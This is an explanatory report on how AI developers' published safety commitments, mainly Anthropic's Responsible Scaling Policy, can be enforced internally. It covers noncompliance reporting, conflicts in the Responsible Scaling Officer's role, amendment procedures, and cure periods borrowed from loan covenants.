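# Enforcing AI developers' published safety commitments through cure periods, escalation and internal committees

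## Published safety commitments and who is meant to enforce them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading ones publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and how it limits those risks. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. A framework usually contains some promises specific enough to be broken. People inside the company are the first in line to enforce those promises, but the published frameworks give little detail on how they would do so.

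Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company describes the catastrophic risks its models pose and explains why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026 and the second, *Risk Report* (2026), on August 14, so a third is due by mid-February 2027. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these documents. In August the company disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

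If no report appears by mid-February, an employee could file a complaint. Anthropic would then have to investigate promptly and, if the complaint proved valid, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The policy sets no new deadline for the missing report, specifies no penalty, and doesn't stop the company from releasing models in the meantime.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, since rushed tests can miss a model's capabilities. But Anthropic itself decided how much its breach mattered and what the rule would be from then on.

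### What a safety framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Most use an if-then rule. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain protections ready against misuse and against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or else hold it back. OpenAI, for example, uses two levels. It does not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development as well.

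METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine address when or how often the developer will run evaluations. All twelve address accountability, but METR counted any stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a framework could be included even if nobody could compel the company to act.

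### Commitments, goals and matters of judgement

Statements in a framework bind the company to very different degrees. The Risk Report schedule is a commitment because it specifies what the company will do and by when, so anyone can check whether the company did it.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals the company hopes to reach, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One of them, archived in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success, and completed it on October 6, 2026. Missing the goal would not have broken a commitment, but failing to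 discuss the miss would have, because Anthropic does commit to discussing missed goals in its Risk Reports.

Other matters are left to the company's judgement. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where no specific commitment applies. A company that considered a pause and decided against it would have done what it said, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had not seriously considered one.

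Some passages mix these kinds. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only where it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. The duty is firm once it applies, but Anthropic decides whether it does. Elsewhere Anthropic undertakes either to keep its safety measures in line with what it has described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures, so it can depart from those measures and still comply if it reports having done so.

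A developer can also turn a commitment into a matter of judgement by editing the document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the framework published by xAI, which develops the Grok models. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August the wording was "we may notify", so an enforcer could no longer treat a failure to notify as a breach.

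### From voluntary promises to legal duties

AI companies' public safety commitments date to July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more signed over the following year. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, piloting an idea METR had proposed earlier that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that first version to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

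At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, and four more joined later, but no one was responsible for enforcing the commitment. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing comparable, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published related documents of narrower scope.

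Legislators then began to attach duties to the documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as quoted by METR, so a developer that breaks its own commitments can now be breaking the law. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

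The promises changed over the same period. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced its strict unilateral commitment to pause, which an enforcer could have held it to, with conditional commitments. Anthropic argued, and repeats in the current version, that the overall danger depends on all developers together, so if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which xAI did not do for its own changes.

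Anthropic handles its legal duties in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it lists alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. A late Risk Report would break the policy but not necessarily the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who calls the compliance document weaker and objects that nothing in it binds Anthropic on models it uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider list of complaints by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including supporting Senate Bill 53.

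### Who acts inside the company

The chief executive usually makes the final decision on releases, but at Anthropic he shares it with the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and is one of the people to whom employees can report a suspected breach. An advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, studies the evidence and makes recommendations. However, under the 2025 text that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group.

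The board of directors sits above the executives. At Anthropic, it approves changes to the policy and receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. A board committee is a smaller group of directors with a specific remit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can review decisions and demand information from management. Only Anthropic also has a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders, helps choose the board and can call for an outside review of a Risk Report.

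Any of these could act as an internal enforcer, a person or body within the organisation charged with making it keep its commitments, but some are better placed to do so than others. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report, so if a report were late, the two people best able to speed it up might also be the two responsible for the delay.

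### The steps between a breach and a consequence

A breach is a failure to do what the company committed to do. Before a breach can have consequences, somebody has to establish that it happened and give notice, a formal statement that the company has broken a particular commitment. Enforcement can then proceed through cure periods, escalation and internal committees.

A cure period is a fixed time after notice in which the company can fix a breach and avoid the penalty. It sets a definite deadline, unlike words such as "promptly". Escalation means passing an unresolved breach to a person or body with more authority, on a set date or after a set trigger, so that whoever missed the deadline no longer makes the decision. A standing committee is a permanent body with its own members and powers, including the power to impose the penalty. Because it exists before anything goes wrong, nobody has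 to assemble it or argue about its membership during a dispute.

In an example with invented numbers, the Responsible Scaling Officer gives notice on February 16, 2027 that the Risk Report is overdue, and the company has thirty days to publish it. If the report is not out by March 18, the case goes automatically to a committee of the board, which may block the next model release until the company publishes it. A stricter rule would also suspend new releases during the thirty days.

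Anthropic's policy contains parts of an enforcement procedure. Anthropic will promptly notify the board if an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. This provides for escalation but sets no specific deadline, and an overdue document might not count as a material safety risk. No developer is known to have combined a cure period, escalation and a standing committee in a single procedure, though each exists somewhere in AI companies, law or other industries.

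### How firm the promises are, and how well companies keep them

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

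The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting what their competitors had already put in writing.

That gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available provisions would have earned 75%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the graders could not tell whether the officer makes the risk decisions or challenges them. No other company scored more than 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, which would ordinarily check whether a company follows its own rules. Only G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates,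 had a clearly described risk committee at management level, and only OpenAI and Naver scored well for one at board level.

The benchmark is deliberately more demanding than current practice. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only documents, so a company with good safety practices but a sparse framework would score badly. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework it then graded, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. These limitations do little to weaken the finding on audit and risk officers, because a company that had such a function would have little reason to leave it out of the document.

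Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's properties and test results, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly whether companies kept the promises they made in 2023. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had themselves made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three quarters of them; the whole team settled the rest.

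Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI satisfied 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, satisfied 13%. On the commitment to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements. Most companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did so because they made no models that produce either.

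Much of the disagreement between the two scorers arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but nothing in the text showed what would count as doing so. The White House also set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that six months after signing, companies publicly report what they have done about each one.

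## How a developer establishes that it has broken a commitment

The deadline for fixing a breach cannot start running until somebody decides that a breach has occurred. At a frontier developer, an employee usually notices a possible breach, and colleagues then judge whether it is one. Anthropic has published a policy on this process, so outsiders can follow most of the steps.

### A report's path through Anthropic

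In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a revised RSP (Responsible Scaling Policy) Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, and it published the policy on March 24. The revision added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

If the Risk Report due by mid-February 2027 did not appear, an employee could first ask why, in case there was an innocent explanation. If they weren't satisfied with the answer, they could file a formal report, under their own name or anonymously. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. AIWI also found that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models seem to have access to the channel. The reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling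 Policy. Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote its analysis.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives employees some choice over who receives a report of a possible breach. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under the officer. Anthropic then investigates, corrects any breach it confirms, and documents the report and the findings.

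Anthropic updates its board each quarter on all reports of potential noncompliance, including those that investigators did not substantiate, so managers cannot keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. It tells the board promptly only if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. A late Risk Report might not count as such a risk, and the directors might then not hear of it for up to three months. Anthropic "may provide public notice" of the more serious cases, so it can keep even those findings private.

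Neither the noncompliance policy nor version 3.4 sets a deadline for correcting a breach. "Promptly" applies to investigating and to notifying the board, while the correction need only be appropriate and proportional. One argument for this flexibility is that a single deadline would not suit every breach. Publishing a finished document might take a day, whereas redoing a flawed evaluation could take months. Anthropic could still set a deadline each time it confirms a breach, but it has not promised to.

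An employee can only report what they know about. Anthropic used to promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, while everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate through a fast-growing company. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to compare the full report with what the company does.

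A smaller group also makes anonymity harder to protect. If only five people know about a skipped test, a report about it may reveal who wrote it, whichever hotline they used. People in that position depend on Anthropic's promise to protect those who report concerns from retaliation. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

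### The officer who approves, interprets and investigates

Under version 3.4 of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives and addresses reports of noncompliance and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.

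These duties can conflict in a single case. Suppose the officer reads an unclear passage as allowing a release, approves it, and then receives a complaint that the release broke the policy. To uphold the complaint, the officer would have to find that they had misread the policy and should not have approved the release. An officer who had failed to secure enough staff for an evaluation would face a similar problem if somebody complained that the evaluation was late.

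Combining the roles has advantages, because the person who applies the policy every day probably understands it best, can spot a problem before anyone files a report, and has the authority to fix it quickly. Most complaints may also be about other people's mistakes rather than the officer's own. The risk is greatest in disputes over major releases, because the officer must approve those releases and the company has the most to lose from a finding against it.

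Anthropic requires that when a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, contained this rule, and version 3.4 repeats it unchanged. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentioned only a process for notifying the officer anonymously.

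The wording leaves several gaps. It does not settle whether a complaint about a release the officer approved counts as one about the officer's conduct, so someone has to decide. It adds a director to the recipients but does not expressly remove the officer from the investigation, and the director need not be independent of management. Version 3.4 has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer. The alternative route offers less protection for those complaints, because an executive who does not report to the officer may well report to the chief executive.

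Anthropic could close most of these gaps without splitting up the officer's job. It could bar anyone who approved a decision from investigating it, and have an independent director receive complaints about either approver. The officer would still handle routine reports and could give evidence in the other cases.

### The channel that California requires

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's requirements for frontier developers. One of those requirements is to comply with the published framework, so breaking a commitment in it can be a reportable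 violation.

The developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. This exception goes further than Anthropic's clause in one respect, because it covers any accused officer or director, including a chief executive, but the law does not specify who should investigate instead.

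Monthly updates make delay more awkward, though they don't set a deadline for correction. A company that has done nothing for three months must have told the reporter so three times, and the reporter can decide whether to go to the authorities. Anthropic makes no comparable promise to keep reporters informed in version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, but its reporting channel is open to all staff and covers the whole policy. An employee complaining about a late Risk Report might need that channel, because Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

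OpenAI's process is more general. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework directs employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate potential noncompliance and to take appropriate and proportional corrective action if it substantiates a report. Like Anthropic, it sets no deadline for doing so.

### What the yearly outside review can find

Employees may miss a breach or decide not to report it. Anthropic therefore promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy and, about once a year, a review by a third party. The third party assesses whether Anthropic kept the policy's "main procedural commitments", with a "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

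A reviewer with access to internal records could check whether Risk Reports came out on time, whether both approvers signed them, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text, whether the board got its quarterly updates, and whether Anthropic investigated complaints and recorded its findings. An insider might excuse a breach of this kind as minor, but an outsider can establish it without expert judgement.

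The reviewer would not decide whether Anthropic had judged the risks correctly. Anthropic could pass the review with a badly reasoned Risk Report if the chief executive and the officer approved it on time and circulated it properly. The policy also does not define which procedural commitments are the main ones. A breach that occurred just after one review might go unexamined for about a year.

A separate process, the external review of a Risk Report, examines substance. Outside experts assess the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and publish their comments. Anthropic must complete such a review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must meet detailed tests of independence. For example, they cannot have a financial interest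 in Anthropic, and their organisation's success cannot depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. For the annual procedural review, Anthropic requires only that the reviewer be a third party, and it does not promise to publish the result. It could strengthen that review considerably by applying the same independence rules and publishing a summary of any breaches found.

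In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy departures from the safety practices set out in the previous report. It must discuss whether certain decisions to use models internally between reports still appear reasonable. These reviews can reveal mistakes that nobody complained about, although the people drafting the report decide which departures are noteworthy.

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who work inside the company throughout the year could notice a breach much sooner than an annual reviewer would. How useful they are for this will depend on whether their job includes checking the company's commitments and on whom they can tell about a breach.

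### When the wording prevents a finding

Even an investigator with full access needs a definite rule to compare with the facts. Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It listed three shortfalls besides the evaluations it had finished three days late, and at least one of them depended on how the policy was interpreted.

That case concerned tests of autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own. Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with others that it considered a better measure of work that would take an expert two to eight hours. The policy could be read as requiring the company to amend the text before making the switch. Anthropic said that the text was ambiguous and the new tests were stronger, and it rewrote the passage. If an employee had complained at the time, they could have been right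 about the procedure even though the new tests were better.

The other two shortfalls were in the testing methods. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to ensure that a model could grow sixfold in scale before reaching a dangerous level. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin confidently, and that it had relied on past observations and rough estimates. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

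Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could hardly have compiled it. The company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. These goals can conflict. Flexibility keeps a company from committing technical breaches when testing methods improve, but each requirement the company loosens gives the people tracking compliance less to check.

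A dispute about OpenAI in February 2026 was almost entirely about how to interpret the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore Senate Bill 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the group argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

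The disagreement was about what a sentence required, so further tests of the model's hacking skills could not have settled it. OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the sentence, and it had a product to release. Its reading may well match what it originally intended, but that reading would have been easier to believe if the company had published the clarification before it had a model the sentence applied to, or if someone without a stake in the release had decided what the sentence meant.

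Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is similarly unclear. One table lists what Anthropic plans to do once AI can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and the entries are worded as firm promises. For instance, Anthropic writes that it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical development work and has AI search them for problems. A footnote explains that the column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and "associated artifacts". Those artifacts include the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic expressly does not treat as hard commitments. If the logs were incomplete once AI reached that level, employees could disagree about whether Anthropic had broken a commitment in the table or missed a goal in the roadmap, and the officer would have to decide.

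Other obligations apply only after Anthropic has reached a conclusion. It must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days run from the determination, staff could spend two months debating whether the model met the description without the company missing the deadline.

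Version 2.2 treated inconclusive testing more strictly. If Anthropic could not show, after comprehensive testing, that a model was far enough below the relevant capability thresholds, it had to act as though the model had passed them. An investigator could therefore have established a breach by showing that the company lacked this evidence and carried on without stronger safeguards. The investigator would not have had to prove that the model was dangerous.

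On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic conceded that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was increasingly difficult to do with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The company still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole system of thresholds and required safeguards.

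### Rewriting a commitment instead of keeping it

A company can break only commitments that are in force, so if it expects to miss a requirement, it can avoid a breach by amending the document first. It can also amend the document after missing a requirement to allow the same conduct in future, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its evaluation interval. When xAI replaced a firm promise to notify law enforcement with a statement that it may do so, it likewise allowed itself not to notify them in later cases.

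Developers sometimes need to rewrite their commitments, because safety testing changes quickly and following a method known to be obsolete would not make a company safer. The reason for a change and its timing both matter. A developer that replaces a weak test with a stronger one preserves the commitment's purpose, but it defeats that purpose if it removes a condition just before the condition would delay a product. Many real changes fall between these cases. The most important example so far is version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

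In its earlier policy, Anthropic's central promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail and put its protections into effect in May 2025. It left most of ASL-4 and above for later, but promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this structure for future models. The table compares the old rules with those in version 3.4.

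| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When may Anthropic go ahead with a dangerous model? | When safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels | No general condition; Anthropic explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks |
| What if it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold? | After full testing, Anthropic treats the model as having reached it | The AI research threshold counts as met once Anthropic determines that it is |
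| What safeguards will more capable models need? | Anthropic specifies them before training or deploying such a model | Anthropic sets out its own plans and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| Do competitors affect the commitment to delay? | No | Yes; Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic attributed the rewrite mainly to the collective-action problem a careful company faces if it stops alone, but it also cited its own experience. It had expected capability thresholds to be fairly clear, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come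 out by the time the trial ended.

The higher levels might also have required safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped and had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered keeping the structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. It instead withdrew the commitment openly before reaching those levels.

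The rejected alternative would probably have been worse for enforcement, because a company that quietly sets an easy standard can report full compliance indefinitely. Withdrawing a promise in public at least shows everyone what has been dropped. But Anthropic's argument supports some changes better than others. Nobody can yet defend against the strongest state attackers, which is a good reason not to promise such a defence, but not in itself a reason to keep training models that would need it. The collective-action argument has to justify continued training, and it depends on a prediction that the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic paused and its competitors did not.

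News coverage focused on Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's argument that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The earlier policy was most valuable as a restraint in that situation, because a company with no serious rivals would lose much less by stopping. Anthropic would answer that the restraint was also most harmful then, since it could let developers with weaker safeguards take the lead.

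Critics also objected that the change was a breach of good faith. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined the company, or defended it in public, partly because it had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe, and the company cannot undo those decisions by explaining the new version well.

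*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making it impossible for itself to back out later.

Both sides have a point. Amending a policy through its own procedure does not breach it, so a complaint through the noncompliance channel would rightly have failed. But readers had treated the commitment as firmer than that, and the company had gained trust from it. The episode also shows the limits of an internal enforcer's power, since even a strict and fully independent officer could not have enforced the promise to pause once the board had approved removing it.

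The amendment procedure is therefore an important part of enforcement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This stops the executives who would have to keep a commitment from removing it alone. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. But if it publishes on that day, employees and outsiders have no time to object beforehand. No rule prevents the company from amending a provision while someone is investigating a suspected breach of it.

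California law adds a weaker version of the publication rule for the frameworks it covers. A large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This discourages silent edits, but a developer can still weaken a commitment for a reason that few people find convincing.

Anthropic has used its procedure often, putting five versions of the policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Several of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers of Risk Reports, and in July it required itself to disclose when it redacts the public version of a report. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, which makes the changes easier to follow.

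Smaller edits can still affect whether an investigator finds a breach. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each draft Risk Report. By version 3.4, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". If the only people who commented had also helped to write the report, that would have broken the earlier promise but perhaps not the later one. The changelog for version 3.1 lists a revision to how the company uses internal feedback, and describes that version's changes as mostly clarifications. A reader would have to compare the two texts to notice that the word "separate" had been removed.

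An amendment procedure could guard against such losses with little added burden. The company could state whether each change makes any commitment easier to satisfy. It could publish weakening changes some weeks before they took effect, except when safety reasons were urgent, and judge suspected breaches by the text in force when they occurred. The board could still have adopted version 3.0 under these rules, but employees and the trust would have had time to argue about it first.

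Many commitments in the current policy would still support a clear finding of breach. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors would pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Proceeding without both approvals would be a clear breach, as would retaliating against an employee who reported a problem. GovAI notes that procedural commitments, such as having a Responsible Scaling Officer, also appeared in every version before the rewrite. In the rewrite, Anthropic mainly removed the unconditional rule about when it must stop.

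One of the remaining commitments, which concerns the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, may soon be tested. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. On November 2, Anthropic warned in documents filed for its stock market listing that it might be approaching the threshold. Eight days later, an updated filing indicated that the threshold should be considered met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report based on coverage by Gizmodo.

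Under version 3.4, a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold counts as highly capable. If the Risk Report due by mid-February 2027 covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must put the report through a full external review. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare the redactions significant, so no single executive can block the review. Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. An employee could check each of these steps against a calendar and report a breach if Anthropic missed one.

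## Cure periods in contracts and statutes, and their record

No frontier developer is known to have given itself a fixed deadline for repairing a broken safety commitment. But lenders have written such deadlines into loan agreements for decades, and several American states have put them into privacy and AI laws. Researchers have studied the loans in detail, but there is much less evidence about how the state laws have worked.

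### The parts of a cure period

Suppose Anthropic adopted a thirty-day cure period and then failed to publish the Risk Report due by mid-February 2027. The rule would have to specify who can give notice. If only the Responsible Scaling Officer could give it, an officer who shared the blame for the delay could postpone the cure deadline by withholding notice. The notice would also have to identify the commitment and the facts, because a vague notice would let the company fix a lesser problem and treat the case as closed.

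The thirty days could run from the breach, from the day someone sends the notice, or from the day the company receives it. Counting from the breach gives the company a reason to look for its own mistakes, but the period might end before anyone notices them.

The rule also needs to define a cure. Publishing the missing report would count, but a hurried two-page document might technically count too, so somebody who did not write the report should check that it contains what the policy requires. If the report is still missing or inadequate on day thirty, a consequence has to follow. The drafters also have to decide which breaches get no cure period. The usual candidates are deliberate breaches, repeated breaches and breaches that nobody can repair.

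### How lenders handle a broken covenant

Covenants are promises about how a borrower will run its business while it owes money. For example, a covenant may require the borrower to deliver its accounts on time or forbid it from selling major assets. Financial covenants set numerical limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Bank loans usually require the borrower to meet these limits every quarter.

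Loan agreements commonly distinguish a default from an event of default. A borrower that pays interest a day late is in default, but it typically has a grace period of a few days before this becomes an event of default and the lender can act. The grace period for late paperwork is often around thirty days. Financial covenants usually have no grace period, partly because a company that had too much debt on September 30 cannot change that figure afterward.

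Chava and Roberts (2008) explain in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* that the borrower files regular compliance reports and must notify the lender immediately if it breaches a covenant. The lender can then cancel any unused credit and demand the whole loan back, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

Lenders rarely go that far. They usually examine the borrower's finances and grant a waiver, which excuses the breach for a fixed period, often in return for new terms. A loan breach therefore often ends without the borrower repairing anything.

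Digital Generation Systems exceeded its permitted debt ratio on September 30, 2005, and received a waiver forty days later, on November 9 (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009 working paper). In exchange, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, added one percentage point to its interest margin, halved its limit on capital spending, and checked that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and its cash flow was very strong the following year.

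A borrower can also ask for new terms before it breaks the old ones. Orion Group Holdings did so in early 2019, when it feared it would miss its financial covenants, and it signed an amended agreement with its lenders that May. AI developers likewise amend safety commitments they expect to miss. Unlike Orion, which needed the consent of the lenders its covenants protected, a developer needs only the approval of its own board or whichever internal body its rules name.

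### What happened to borrowers after a breach

Companies that break covenants tend to be doing badly, so they might cut spending even if their lenders did nothing. Chava and Roberts therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just on either side of a covenant's limit. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company worth $1.05 billion should differ little from one worth $0.95 billion, except that the second has given its lender the right to intervene.

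The researchers studied loans from 1994 to 2005 that required the borrower to maintain a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio, which is the ratio of a company's short-term assets to its short-term debts. Both measures have standard definitions, so the researchers could identify breaches from company accounts. About 31% of the companies with a net worth covenant broke it at some point, as did 37% of those with a current ratio covenant.

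After a breach, companies cut their quarterly capital spending by about 1% of their capital stock, a 13% drop from what they had been investing before. The result was nearly the same when the researchers looked only at companies close to the limit. Companies that had not borrowed from their lender before cut investment by 1.7% of capital, compared with 0.2% for those with a long-standing lender. A breach thus seems to have had the heaviest consequences where the lender had the least reason to trust the managers. Chava and Roberts caution that less investment is not necessarily better, since a lender may block a good project as well as a wasteful one.

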